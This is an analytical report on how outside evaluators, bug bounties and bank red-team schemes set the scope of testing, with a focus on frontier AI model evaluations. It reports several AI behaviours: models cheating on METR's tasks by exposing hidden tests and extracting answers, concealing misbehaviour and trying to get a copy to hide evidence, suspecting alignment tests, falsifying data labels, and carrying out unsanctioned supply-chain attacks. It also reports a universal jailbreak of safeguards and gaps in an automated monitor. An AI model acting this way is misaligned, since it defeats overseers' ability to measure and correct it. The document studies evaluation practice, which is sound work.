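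CAISI and SecureBio also answered different questions. CAISI compared GPT-5.5 with a helpful-only version of GPT-5 and saw no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security. SecureBio judged that GPT-5.5's potential to help experts plan sophisticated work remained a critical biosecurity concern. Both can be right, since a model can be dangerous without being more dangerous than its predecessor. But a developer that hired only one of them would have received either a fairly reassuring answer or a fairly worrying one.

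Apollo's test of the same model shows what evaluators can learn from access to the reasoning. Apollo tested whether the model would hide its ability in a task where it had an incentive to score below 50%. The model answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. In 52% of those runs, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the runs without the incentive. Some of the reasoning named the kind of test. These signs are the main reason to doubt the score, and an evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed them.

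Evaluators do not all get access to a model's reasoning, even when they test the same model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that METR and Apollo have used reasoning traces in their evaluations since GPT-5. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use. They had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of GPT-5. Their comparison of the two companies' models therefore also reflects different levels of access, and they had less chance of noticing if GPT-5 suspected a test than if a Claude model did.

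### The safeguards that AISI could not check

AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability and the safeguards meant to stop attackers from using it. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had not completed it, but this is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at the task, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. AISI's shorter expert-level tasks provided stronger evidence. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them within five tries and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, although the margins of error were also wide.

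AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the safeguards. It elicited forbidden content for every malicious request in the set, including in long tasks where the model uses tools. The testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that inserted the same bypass into each exchange and preserved it between turns. OpenAI later used this attack to show why testers need custom software. It argued that testing by a team that could only type prompts might support only a narrow claim about resistance to simple prompting.

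OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. AISI was supposed to check the result, but the version it received had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model anyway. Neither the time limit nor the agreed list of dangers caused this gap, so testers can be unable to make a check even when the written scope includes it.

OpenAI did have other evidence, from separate campaigns it had commissioned from outside red-teamers. It reports that the final configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that those campaigns had found and confirmed. This shows that the repairs stopped known attacks, but it is little evidence that they would stop attacks adapted to the new safeguards. Nasr and colleagues found the same gap in earlier tests of defences. An AISI team with a working version could have spent another six hours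 looking for a different jailbreak.

In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should make that decision alone. Hashim concedes that the new safeguards may have been sound and that OpenAI also monitors accounts and bans suspicious users. His objection is still hard to answer, because AISI had found a serious failure in an earlier version and could have tested the repair if OpenAI had delayed the release long enough to supply a correctly configured version.

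### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a guide to running the model in Codex, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR used this access to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

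The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark the work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
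|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. For GPT-5.4, released a few months earlier, the same choice of rule had changed METR's estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. METR does not treat any of the three figures for Sol as a robust measurement. More runs of the same tasks would narrow the intervals but would not settle which rule is right, because a run in which the model takes a shortcut does not show whether it could have done the work honestly. METR would need tasks that are harder to cheat on, or instructions that discourage cheating, since it thinks the wording of a task affects how often models cheat.

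METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this main conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had measured and shared with it. METR's conclusion was also weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, while METR said only that the model did not meet the more extreme "Critical" threshold.

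METR set out to measure the model's capabilities, but it also learned about its alignment. Besides the cheating, it saw the model conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI told it about internal incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring caught such obvious faults, it would probably also catch a model that was systematically seeking power. It said a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

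The reassuring half of this argument seems weaker, because clumsy faults are easier to catch than careful ones. METR itself says that a test shortly before release cannot show whether models are learning to evade the monitors, because finding that out would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

METR's report was published under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. METR says that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that it changed none of METR's conclusions. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Most of the published tests don't include a comparable account of who could have blocked which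 findings.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Apollo received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, and Apollo has indicated that it had less than the full period between those dates. According to the system card, as miclchen quotes it, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo gives the same account in one line of its own list.

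This is the clearest published case of a short schedule preventing a whole kind of finding. Apollo had time to run its existing tests, but when it ran them on Sonnet 4.5 four months earlier, it found strong signs that the model recognised them as tests. Repeating them on a newer model might have produced a low rate of deception that nobody could interpret. By declining, Apollo avoided giving false reassurance, but the public learned nothing from it about the model's alignment. Anthropic's system card still has a section for external testing by Apollo Research, next to one for AISI, so anyone who counts external tests from the table of contents will include one that gave no verdict.

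In September, Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, or about one in 600, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41% to 51% of samples included a stated suspicion of being tested. Apollo still published the rates and concluded that, given this suspicion and the short time, they were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Publishing the rates with that caveat is more informative than publishing nothing, as long as readers see the caveat too.

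Later that month AISI published an evaluation of Astra with a less favorable result. In AISI's simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which means tampering with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. By contrast, Astra had looked far better than its predecessor when testers gave it an opportunity to falsify data labels.

The two results are compatible. The evaluators tested different behaviour, may have had different versions of the model, and compared it with partly different predecessors. Astra's suspicion of tests may also have affected one set of scenarios more than the other. But nobody could have predicted AISI's result from Apollo's falling rate of falsified labels, and many more runs of the labelling scenario would not have revealed it.

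### Two companies test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each using its own internal safety and misalignment evaluations. They published their findings that August. OpenAI (2025) describes the exercise as the first of its kind.

Having a rival company test a model has an advantage over internal testing. A company sees its own test scores throughout development and can unintentionally adjust its models to improve those particular scores, but it can't do this with a rival's private tests. The rival also understands how such models work, which many outside evaluators have to learn from scratch.

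Two leading developers that test each other's models may both fail to look for the same dangers, because their methods and concerns are similar. Each also has a commercial interest in how the other's results look, although the prospect of being tested in return gives both a reason to be fair. Tests that one company built for its own models may also elicit less bad behaviour from another's, so a low rate could mean either that the model is safer or that the test suited it badly.

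### Who writes the terms

OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these tests covered autonomous work over long periods, scheming and deception, planning laboratory work, and hacking. Evaluators who choose their own methods may still have little say over the subject, and sometimes the developer also supplies the questions. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for AISI's jailbreak test of GPT-5.5 and some of the prompts for outside tests of the model's biological safeguards. Experts who wrote their own scoring rules for the biological tests had to match them to OpenAI's list of biological risks. On AI self-improvement, the model's system card reports only OpenAI's own tests.

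OpenAI's September 2026 principles for assessors put part of this practice in writing. Constantin reports that they give the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is ordinary caution for a working jailbreak, since early publication would help attackers. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is evidence that a model deceives its developers, because no outsider could use it to cause harm, and the delay lets the company present the problem and its solution together.

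OpenAI uses an automated monitor to read records of its models' internal work, sort misbehaviour into categories, and rate its severity. To test how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI reran it on cases from a known category after removing that category from its instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so most of the unlisted misbehaviour would have been flagged without anyone looking at it.

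The monitor had a category for misbehaviour that fit nowhere else, but it caught only some of the cases that the deleted category had held. The same was true of the "all other problems" branch in the car experiment. OpenAI says it is developing further stages that would pass unusual, less severe cases to reviewers.

Developers also decide much of what the public hears about a test. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as its outside testers. It said they had received early versions of o3 as well as release candidates, and that it reports their findings "where possible and relevant". If the company judged a test irrelevant, the system card would omit both the test and its terms.

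### The promise of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz describes this as a response to a similar pledge from Anthropic. The promise came after details of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems carried out an attack, had alarmed the field.

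Later that month, Apollo Research gave examples of dangers that only such access might reveal, including a model that interferes with its successor's training and monitors that do not cover every internal use of a model.

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research's pilot is the longest of those whose length has been published. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, about 40 times as long as Apollo had for GPT-6 Astra. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

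METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can use intermediate versions of the model, records of training and testing, and the monitors' reports. It recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring, and the two have provisionally agreed on another stress test.

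Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. The fourth pilot is Transluce's six-week review of alignment evaluations. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the main objections. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks conversations matter because employees can tell outsiders what they have failed to ask about. This is the best argument in the dispute, because assessors can only request documents they suspect exist, whereas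 an employee's remark may reveal a danger nobody had listed.

Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee with a serious concern would therefore be unable to raise it with Apollo without OpenAI knowing, which is likely to discourage the people whose information is most awkward for the company. Apollo also cannot publish what its staff learn in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

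OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI acted voluntarily and chose credible partners, but says the pilots fall short of what Altman promised.

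Some of the limits have good reasons. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and considers it reasonable for them to check reports for intellectual property. Without such protection, a company would probably share less. Security is also a concern. In autumn 2026 AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own cyber tests. It has since tightened the security of its evaluations but has more work to do. Interviews and document requests also take up the time of the researchers who know the systems best.

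These reasons justify confidentiality rules, secure rooms and a limit on the number of interviews. They are weaker reasons for stopping an approved assessor, working on site under a confidentiality agreement, from reading staff messages about the model under review. A company could limit this access to the channels for one training run, much as OpenAI has restricted METR's pilot. METR will then examine the same run that OpenAI's tests and monitors have already covered, and if it is allowed to publish its findings, outsiders will be able to count some of the failures that those tests and monitors missed.

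## What bug bounties reveal about scope and reward

A bug bounty is an open offer to pay outsiders for flaws they find in a product. The company publishes a list of what counts, and anyone who accepts the rules can start looking. Participants, usually called hunters, send reports to the company's reviewers. If the reviewers accept a report, the company fixes the flaw and pays the hunter. Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, started one of the first programmes in 1995.

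Unlike red teams, bug bounty hunters have no fixed time limit and choose what to work on. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. The company still sets the scope. In *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy*, Elazari argues that companies and the platforms that host their bounties mostly dictate the rules on take-it-or-leave-it terms. Many programmes publish their rules and some of their results, so researchers can compare far more bounty programmes than private engagements.

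### Rules and results

*The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examines the rules of 111 programmes on HackerOne, one of the main platforms that host bug bounties. Most companies offered their main websites as targets and excluded sites that other firms ran for them. Some companies also excluded denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with requests, because they already knew their systems were vulnerable to them. An exclusion can therefore mark a known weakness as well as an area the company considers safe.

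For 54 of the programmes, the researchers could compare the rules with the number of bugs the company had resolved. Programmes with a statement about public disclosure had resolved about 60 more bugs than otherwise similar ones. Those with a clause about duplicate reports had resolved about 47 more, and those that gave access to the source code about 46 more, although the evidence for these two was weaker. Promises about legal action had no clear relationship to the number of bugs resolved.

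These correlations may not be causal, since a company that takes its bounty seriously may both write more careful rules and treat hunters better. The analysis fitted ten variables to only 54 programmes, and none of the variables directly measured how much of a company's system was in scope. Longer rules were associated with more bugs, perhaps because they described larger scopes, but this association disappeared once the researchers accounted for the individual clauses.

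### How hunters choose where to look

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24. When hunters listed their reasons for choosing a programme, 36 mentioned the reward and 28 the scope. In the ratings, scope came first with a score of 0.156, and reward came second with 0.120. The model behind these scores gives the chance that a hunter rates scope above reward as

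0.156 ÷ (0.156 + 0.120) = 0.57.

That lead is narrow, and scope and reward are hard to separate, because hunters value a wide scope partly for giving them more chances to find a flaw that pays. Fifteen of the 24 interviewees preferred larger scopes. Three looked mainly at the rewards for minor and moderate flaws because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. A higher top prize would do little to change where those three search.

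The kind of hunters a programme attracts may also affect how deeply they search. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (Hata, Guo and Babar, 2017) examined 82 programmes with 2,504 contributors. The most active contributors either specialised in a few products, such as the Chromium and Firefox browsers, or worked across many programmes. In a follow-up survey, the generalists spent at most half a day on each bug, while the specialists typically spent several days. Only seven people responded, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern holds more widely, a programme that attracts mostly generalists will rarely receive reports of flaws that take a week to find, even though it has no deadline.

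### A threefold reward at Google

Google provided a better test of the effect of pay in July 2024, when it raised its maximum reward from $31,337 to $101,010. The largest increases were for flaws in its most sensitive systems, and rewards for the least important systems stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analysed 957 bugs that 487 people reported in 2023 and 2024. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, the software in scope did not change much in 2024.

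The table shows how many more bugs Google received each month after the change. Elasticity is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 0.21 means that doubling the reward goes with about 21% more bugs.

| Kind of bug | Extra bugs per month | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
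| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 3.2 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| In the most sensitive systems | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Pay affected both which flaws hunters reported and how many. The share of all bugs that were in the most sensitive systems rose from about 1% to about 7%, while the share in ordinary Google applications fell by half. Severe bugs increased much less in proportion to pay. This makes sense if hunters were following the price list, since the highest rewards were for flaws in particular places.

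Much of the increase in these valuable bugs came from hunters who were already taking part. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, although a few of them were unusually productive. Some of the established hunters could probably have found such flaws earlier but considered other work more worthwhile. The flaws were in scope all along, so a low reward can keep flaws from being found, though less completely than an exclusion does.

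The evidence that pay caused the change is stronger for the most sensitive systems than for bugs in general. The total rose by 37%, but tests for a sudden effect in July 2024 were inconclusive. When Wang and colleagues excluded Google's cloud products, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in the most sensitive systems and in exceptional reports remained. Google launched a separate cloud bounty in October 2024, and the publicity may have brought in reports. Findings in the most sensitive systems tapered off later in 2025, perhaps because hunters had already found the easier bugs.

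### Outsiders, insiders and attackers

Paying outsiders to find flaws is less useful if a company's own staff would have found the same ones. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compares the two groups using 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders submitted about half of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

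Insiders and outsiders reported significantly different kinds of flaw in both browsers. In Chromium, insiders most often reported flaws that involved reading or writing outside the memory set aside for some data, while outsiders most often reported the program using memory it had already released. About 79% of outsiders' Chromium reports concerned versions in general use, compared with 50% of insiders' reports. Some of these differences must arise because insiders see unfinished code first and can fix it before release. With so many reports, even small differences are statistically significant.

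A second person independently reported only about 9% of the flaws in released versions of each browser. A capture–recapture estimate based on this overlap would exaggerate the number of flaws remaining. The method treats a small overlap as evidence that many flaws remain, but the overlap is small partly because companies often repair a reported flaw before a second person has time to find it.

Atefi and colleagues also identified flaws that attackers had used, 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. Of the exploited Firefox flaws with a severity rating, 62.5% were critical, compared with 25.8% of outsiders' reports. The Firefox component that attackers exploited most often was one that outsiders rarely reported on. There are too few exploited flaws to conclude much about particular components, but they show that a bounty can produce thousands of valid reports in which the mix of flaws differs from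 the mix attackers use.

### What reviewers reject

Reviewers may reject a vulnerability report because its claim is false or because it describes a real flaw that the rules exclude. In *Why Some Bug-bounty Vulnerability Reports are Invalid?* (ESEM 2021), Shafigh, Benatallah and colleagues studied rejected reports that HackerOne had made public. The most common reason for rejection was that the report was out of scope, followed by false alarms. Reports were most often out of scope because of the type of flaw they described.

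For *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports, 1,400 of which reviewers had rejected. In one case, a bug hunter showed that a website revealed the location of files on its server. The problem was real, but the reviewer closed the report because the site was out of scope. When GPT-5 classified reports from their text alone, it correctly labelled 91% of the valid ones in the test set but only 28% of the invalid ones. Many of its errors were on reports of plausible flaws that only someone who knew the scope would reject, and others were on reports with too little text to judge.

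Public reports are a poor guide to how often companies reject submissions. About 14% of the public reports that Zheng and colleagues collected were invalid, whereas Laszka and colleagues cite rates of 35% to 55% across whole platforms. Google says about 90% of the submissions it receives have little or no practical importance for security.

Some exclusions apply to many companies at once. HackerOne's *Core Ineligible Findings* is a default list of problems, and reviewers close reports of them as invalid except in rare cases with a clear security impact. A company that wants reports of a listed problem can say so in its own rules. If most companies leave the default alone, hunters have little reason to look for those problems on the platform.

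### Which AI failures earn a reward

OpenAI's first public bounty, in April 2023, paid for security flaws but excluded jailbreaks and false answers. The company said that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate bugs that it can fix directly, and it asked people to report them through a feedback form.

In 2026 OpenAI added a safety bounty for problems that do not count as security flaws. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the bounty covers harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, including forbidden actions at scale on the company's own website. It also pays for prompt injection, but only if the attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that jailbreaks remain outside the programme, though OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for particular kinds of harm. Two of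 these campaigns, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), concerned biology.

| OpenAI programme | What earns a reward | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Security bounty | Conventional security flaws | Safety problems, which may go to the safety bounty |
| Safety bounty | Reliable prompt injection, data leaks and harmful actions by agents; other flaws case by case | Jailbreaks and other content-policy bypasses without demonstrable harm |
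| Agent biology bounty, from July 2025 | One prompt that makes ChatGPT agent answer all ten biology and chemistry questions | Jailbreaks of any other model |
| GPT-5.5 biology bounty, April to June 2026 | One prompt that makes the model answer all five biology questions | Jailbreaks outside the Codex desktop app |

OpenAI used to exclude nearly all model misbehaviour from its bug bounty, but now pays for some of it if the hunter can show harm. The rule for unlisted flaws still reflects the old reasoning, since it requires a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A hunter who found that a model gives slightly biased medical advice to millions of people would have trouble meeting that test, because no single conversation shows much harm and no single change would fix the bias.

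The jailbreak campaigns are also very narrow. AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was for hacking requests, so it would have earned the $25,000 biology reward only if it also worked on the five biology questions. Contests make up for some of this narrowness, since the one Kahn describes pays for jailbreaks of models from several companies.

Other developers have opened AI bounties with different aims. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic programme for testing the company's safety defences and Microsoft's Zero Day Quest, announced in 2024, which concerned the security of AI and cloud products. Google added AI products to its existing bounty for abuse in 2025. The bounty then received more reports of exceptional quality, and most of the additional ones were about the new AI products. New products may simply have more flaws, but the bounty did not reward hunters for reporting them until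 Google changed the scope.

HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* shows a similar pattern across the industry. In the year to June 2025, the number of programmes that either included AI or received a valid AI report rose by 270% to 1,121. Valid AI reports rose by 210%, so the average number per programme fell by about 16%. Most of the growth in findings could therefore have come from more companies asking for them, without AI systems becoming any less secure.

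Bug bounties still pay more for conventional security. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top security payout to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), almost seven times the largest reward in the GPT-5.5 biology bounty. The Google study suggests that higher pay will attract skilled hunters to the best-paid targets. It is less clear that they would give up jailbreaks for those targets, because very few of Google's hunters moved between its programmes when rewards changed.

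### Testing the reasons for exclusion

One argument for excluding jailbreaks is that they have no single fix. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a model that refuses one wording of a request may accept another. This is a good reason not to pay separately for many variations on the same trick, but a weaker reason to ignore jailbreaks altogether. OpenAI's campaigns show that it considers some of them worth paying for, and its repairs to GPT-5.5's safeguards show that a company can act on such reports without a complete fix.

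Another argument against a broad scope is that it would bring in more reports than anyone could read. *How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024) found that open-source maintainers considered the pressure to review reports one of their greatest challenges. AI has made this worse by helping people write plausible reports of flaws that do not exist. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes how Google froze the program amid a flood of such reports.

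But a company can reduce the load of reports without narrowing the list of dangers, by limiting who submits reports and how often. Laszka (2016) recounts that 54% of submissions to HackerOne were invalid before the platform let companies require a good record of earlier reports or cap the number a hunter could send in a given period. HackerOne said these measures reduced the invalid share to around 25%. Requiring a record puts newcomers at a disadvantage, however, and both measures date from before AI could write hundreds of reports.

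The last argument is that harmful answers are hard to verify. Reviewers can run an attack on a server to see whether it works, but like the raters in the STAR exercise, they may disagree about whether a story is hateful. OpenAI's biology bounties make success easier to check by fixing the questions in advance and requiring one prompt that gets the model to answer them all, but this excludes jailbreaks that work only on other questions.

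Conventional security reports require judgement too. Zheng and colleagues found that hunters with better reputations received more favourable decisions on nearly identical reports. Reports therefore vary in how hard they are to verify, and a single offensive answer is much harder to verify than an agent sending a user's files to a stranger.

### Why valid reports cannot measure what the rules exclude

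Suppose a product has N flaws of a certain kind. Hunters find a fraction f of them and report a fraction r of what they find, and reviewers accept a fraction a of those reports. Ignoring duplicates, the expected number of valid reports is

N × f × r × a.

If the rules exclude that kind of flaw and reviewers apply them strictly, *a* is zero, and so is the number of valid reports, however many such flaws the product has.

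Counting rejected reports too does not solve the problem, because an exclusion also reduces f and r. Hunters who read the rules look elsewhere, and those who find an excluded flaw may not report it. Two of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they might not report a possible bug, to avoid an argument about scope. In HackerOne's survey, *The 2021 Hacker Report*, half of hackers said they had left a bug unreported. The reasons included having no channel for reporting it (27%) and the lack of a bounty (19%).

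A change in scope can make flaws seem to disappear. The bounty platform huntr used to accept reports on any open-source project hosted on GitHub. Ayala and colleagues describe how it dropped every project unrelated to AI or machine learning after a change of ownership in 2023. Valid reports on the dropped projects would have stopped on huntr that November, even though the change did nothing to make the software safer.

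To learn how common an excluded failure is, a company has to pay people to look for it, at least for a while. *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new rules already include temporary campaigns with higher rewards for new features. A company could do the same for an excluded kind of failure, such as jailbreaks that work on only one subject. It could limit the cost by accepting a fixed number of reports from hunters with good records, and publish how many were real and how many it already knew about.

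## How security, finance and AI audit rules set scope

A bank usually knows better than any outsider which of its systems matter most, but it also has the most to lose if testers break into them. Financial regulators therefore let banks help set the scope of their own security tests, but not alone. British regulators have used the CBEST scheme since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar framework, TIBER-EU. An EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires the most important financial firms to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules for DORA tests and follows TIBER-EU closely.

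In all three, testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the bank. They attack its live systems, and most staff don't know about the test.

### Who decides what to test in a bank

| Decision | CBEST | DORA, following TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Functions to test | Regulator names them; bank proposes the systems behind them | Bank lists all its critical functions, selects some and explains each omission |
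| Threat intelligence | Independent, accredited company that the bank hires | Outside company that the bank hires |
| Attack scenarios | Intelligence company writes them; bank approves them | Intelligence company proposes them; bank selects at least three; authority approves the resulting report |
| Approval of scope | Bank and regulator agree on it | Bank's management body, then the authority |
| Testing time | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks of active testing |

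CBEST and DORA differ mainly in who first proposes the scope. Under CBEST, the regulator names the services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system. The bank then proposes which systems to test and explains why, and the two sides agree on what the testers will try to do to those systems. Under DORA, the bank makes the first selection but must also list the functions it leaves out.

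Suppose a bank has 14 critical functions and wants to leave out an old payments system because an attack might crash it. The authority will see the system on the list, read the reason and decide whether to approve the scope. The bank repeats the reason in the report it submits after the test. A bank usually can't include everything, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) suggests a maximum of ten functions per test, but the authority still knows which four were left out. A developer that hires a red team for a chatbot doesn't have to disclose the uses it left out.

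The bank also has limited control over the list of dangers. The intelligence company studies who might attack the bank and how, then proposes scenarios that cover every function in scope. These must include at least one that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes secrets. The bank then chooses three, with advice from the authority. One of the three may be a "scenario-X", which can use a method that no attacker is known to have tried. This option allows the test to cover dangers outside the usual list, but the bank can decline it.

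When a function is out of scope, testers can't target it, but they may still be allowed to go through it to reach another system. The ECB lets testers use the bank's entire computer infrastructure to reach their target systems. If the old payments system has a weak server that leads to customer accounts, the testers may still find it.

Twelve weeks is about 60 working days, compared with the three days Apollo Research had for GPT-6 Astra. Testers can still get stuck, so the bank may give them a "leg-up", such as an account on its internal network. Without one, they could spend all their time on a strong outer defence and never find the weaknesses behind it. The testers' report lists each leg-up, so readers can tell what the team achieved without help. OpenAI's decision to turn off content filters for SecureBio served a similar purpose to a leg-up.

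Testers still may not bribe, threaten or blackmail employees, and the ECB acknowledges that real attackers can have months to prepare and no legal limits. The bank also chooses and pays the testers. CBEST partly addresses this conflict of interest by making testers responsible for telling the regulator if they suspect that a bank has manipulated the process. The Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* gives examples such as changing the scope to exclude vulnerable systems, warning security staff about the test and pressing for a positive report. A company that reports its client may lose future work, so testers probably report only the more blatant cases.

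### What the bank tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* reviews 13 tests. Attack tactics succeeded 469 times, about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had not installed security updates, and staff at some kept passwords in spreadsheets or shared folders. Help desks did too little to check who was calling. At some firms, poorly tuned monitoring made attacks harder to notice early, and weak barriers between networks let an intruder move from less important systems to critical ones.

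The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* had also stressed basic security, and it already described that message as a repeat. The message may recur because different firms make the same mistakes each year, or because firms fix individual flaws without fixing the causes, which the 2025 review warns against. The choice of scenarios may also contribute. The most common in 2025 were attacks through suppliers, deception of staff and malicious insiders, and testers who keep simulating these will keep finding the weaknesses they exploit.

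The reviews show that threat-led tests find serious problems in well-funded, closely supervised firms, but are much weaker evidence about what the tests miss. A success rate cannot be calculated from the 469 successes without the number of failed attempts, and nobody has published a comparison of the functions banks tested with those they left out.

Completing a test also does not show that a bank is secure. According to the Bundesbank's *TIBER-DE*, a TIBER test has no pass or fail and succeeds if the participants carry it out correctly. A bank whose testers reached every target can still receive the official attestation. Under DORA, the attestation gives the dates, the functions in scope, any of those functions left untested, and the number of days of active testing. A statement that outsiders tested an AI model has a similarly limited meaning but often lacks those details.

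### When a financial auditor cannot see enough

International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705) requires financial auditors to say when limits on their work affect their conclusions. If a company's managers impose a limit after the audit has begun and the auditor thinks it is likely to affect the opinion, the auditor must ask them to remove it. If they refuse, the auditor informs the people who oversee the managers, usually the board, and looks for other evidence.

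Suppose a retailer won't let its auditor count the stock in one warehouse. The auditor may be able to work out the amount from delivery records and later sales, and can then still give a clean opinion. If that evidence is insufficient, the auditor has to judge how much an undetected error could affect the financial statements.

If the error could be material but would affect only the stock figure, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of what the auditor could not check. If the error could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor must withdraw where that is practicable and legal, or else disclaim an opinion, which means stating that no conclusion is possible. A related standard, ISA 210, generally bars auditors from accepting work if management's proposed limits would make a disclaimer necessary.

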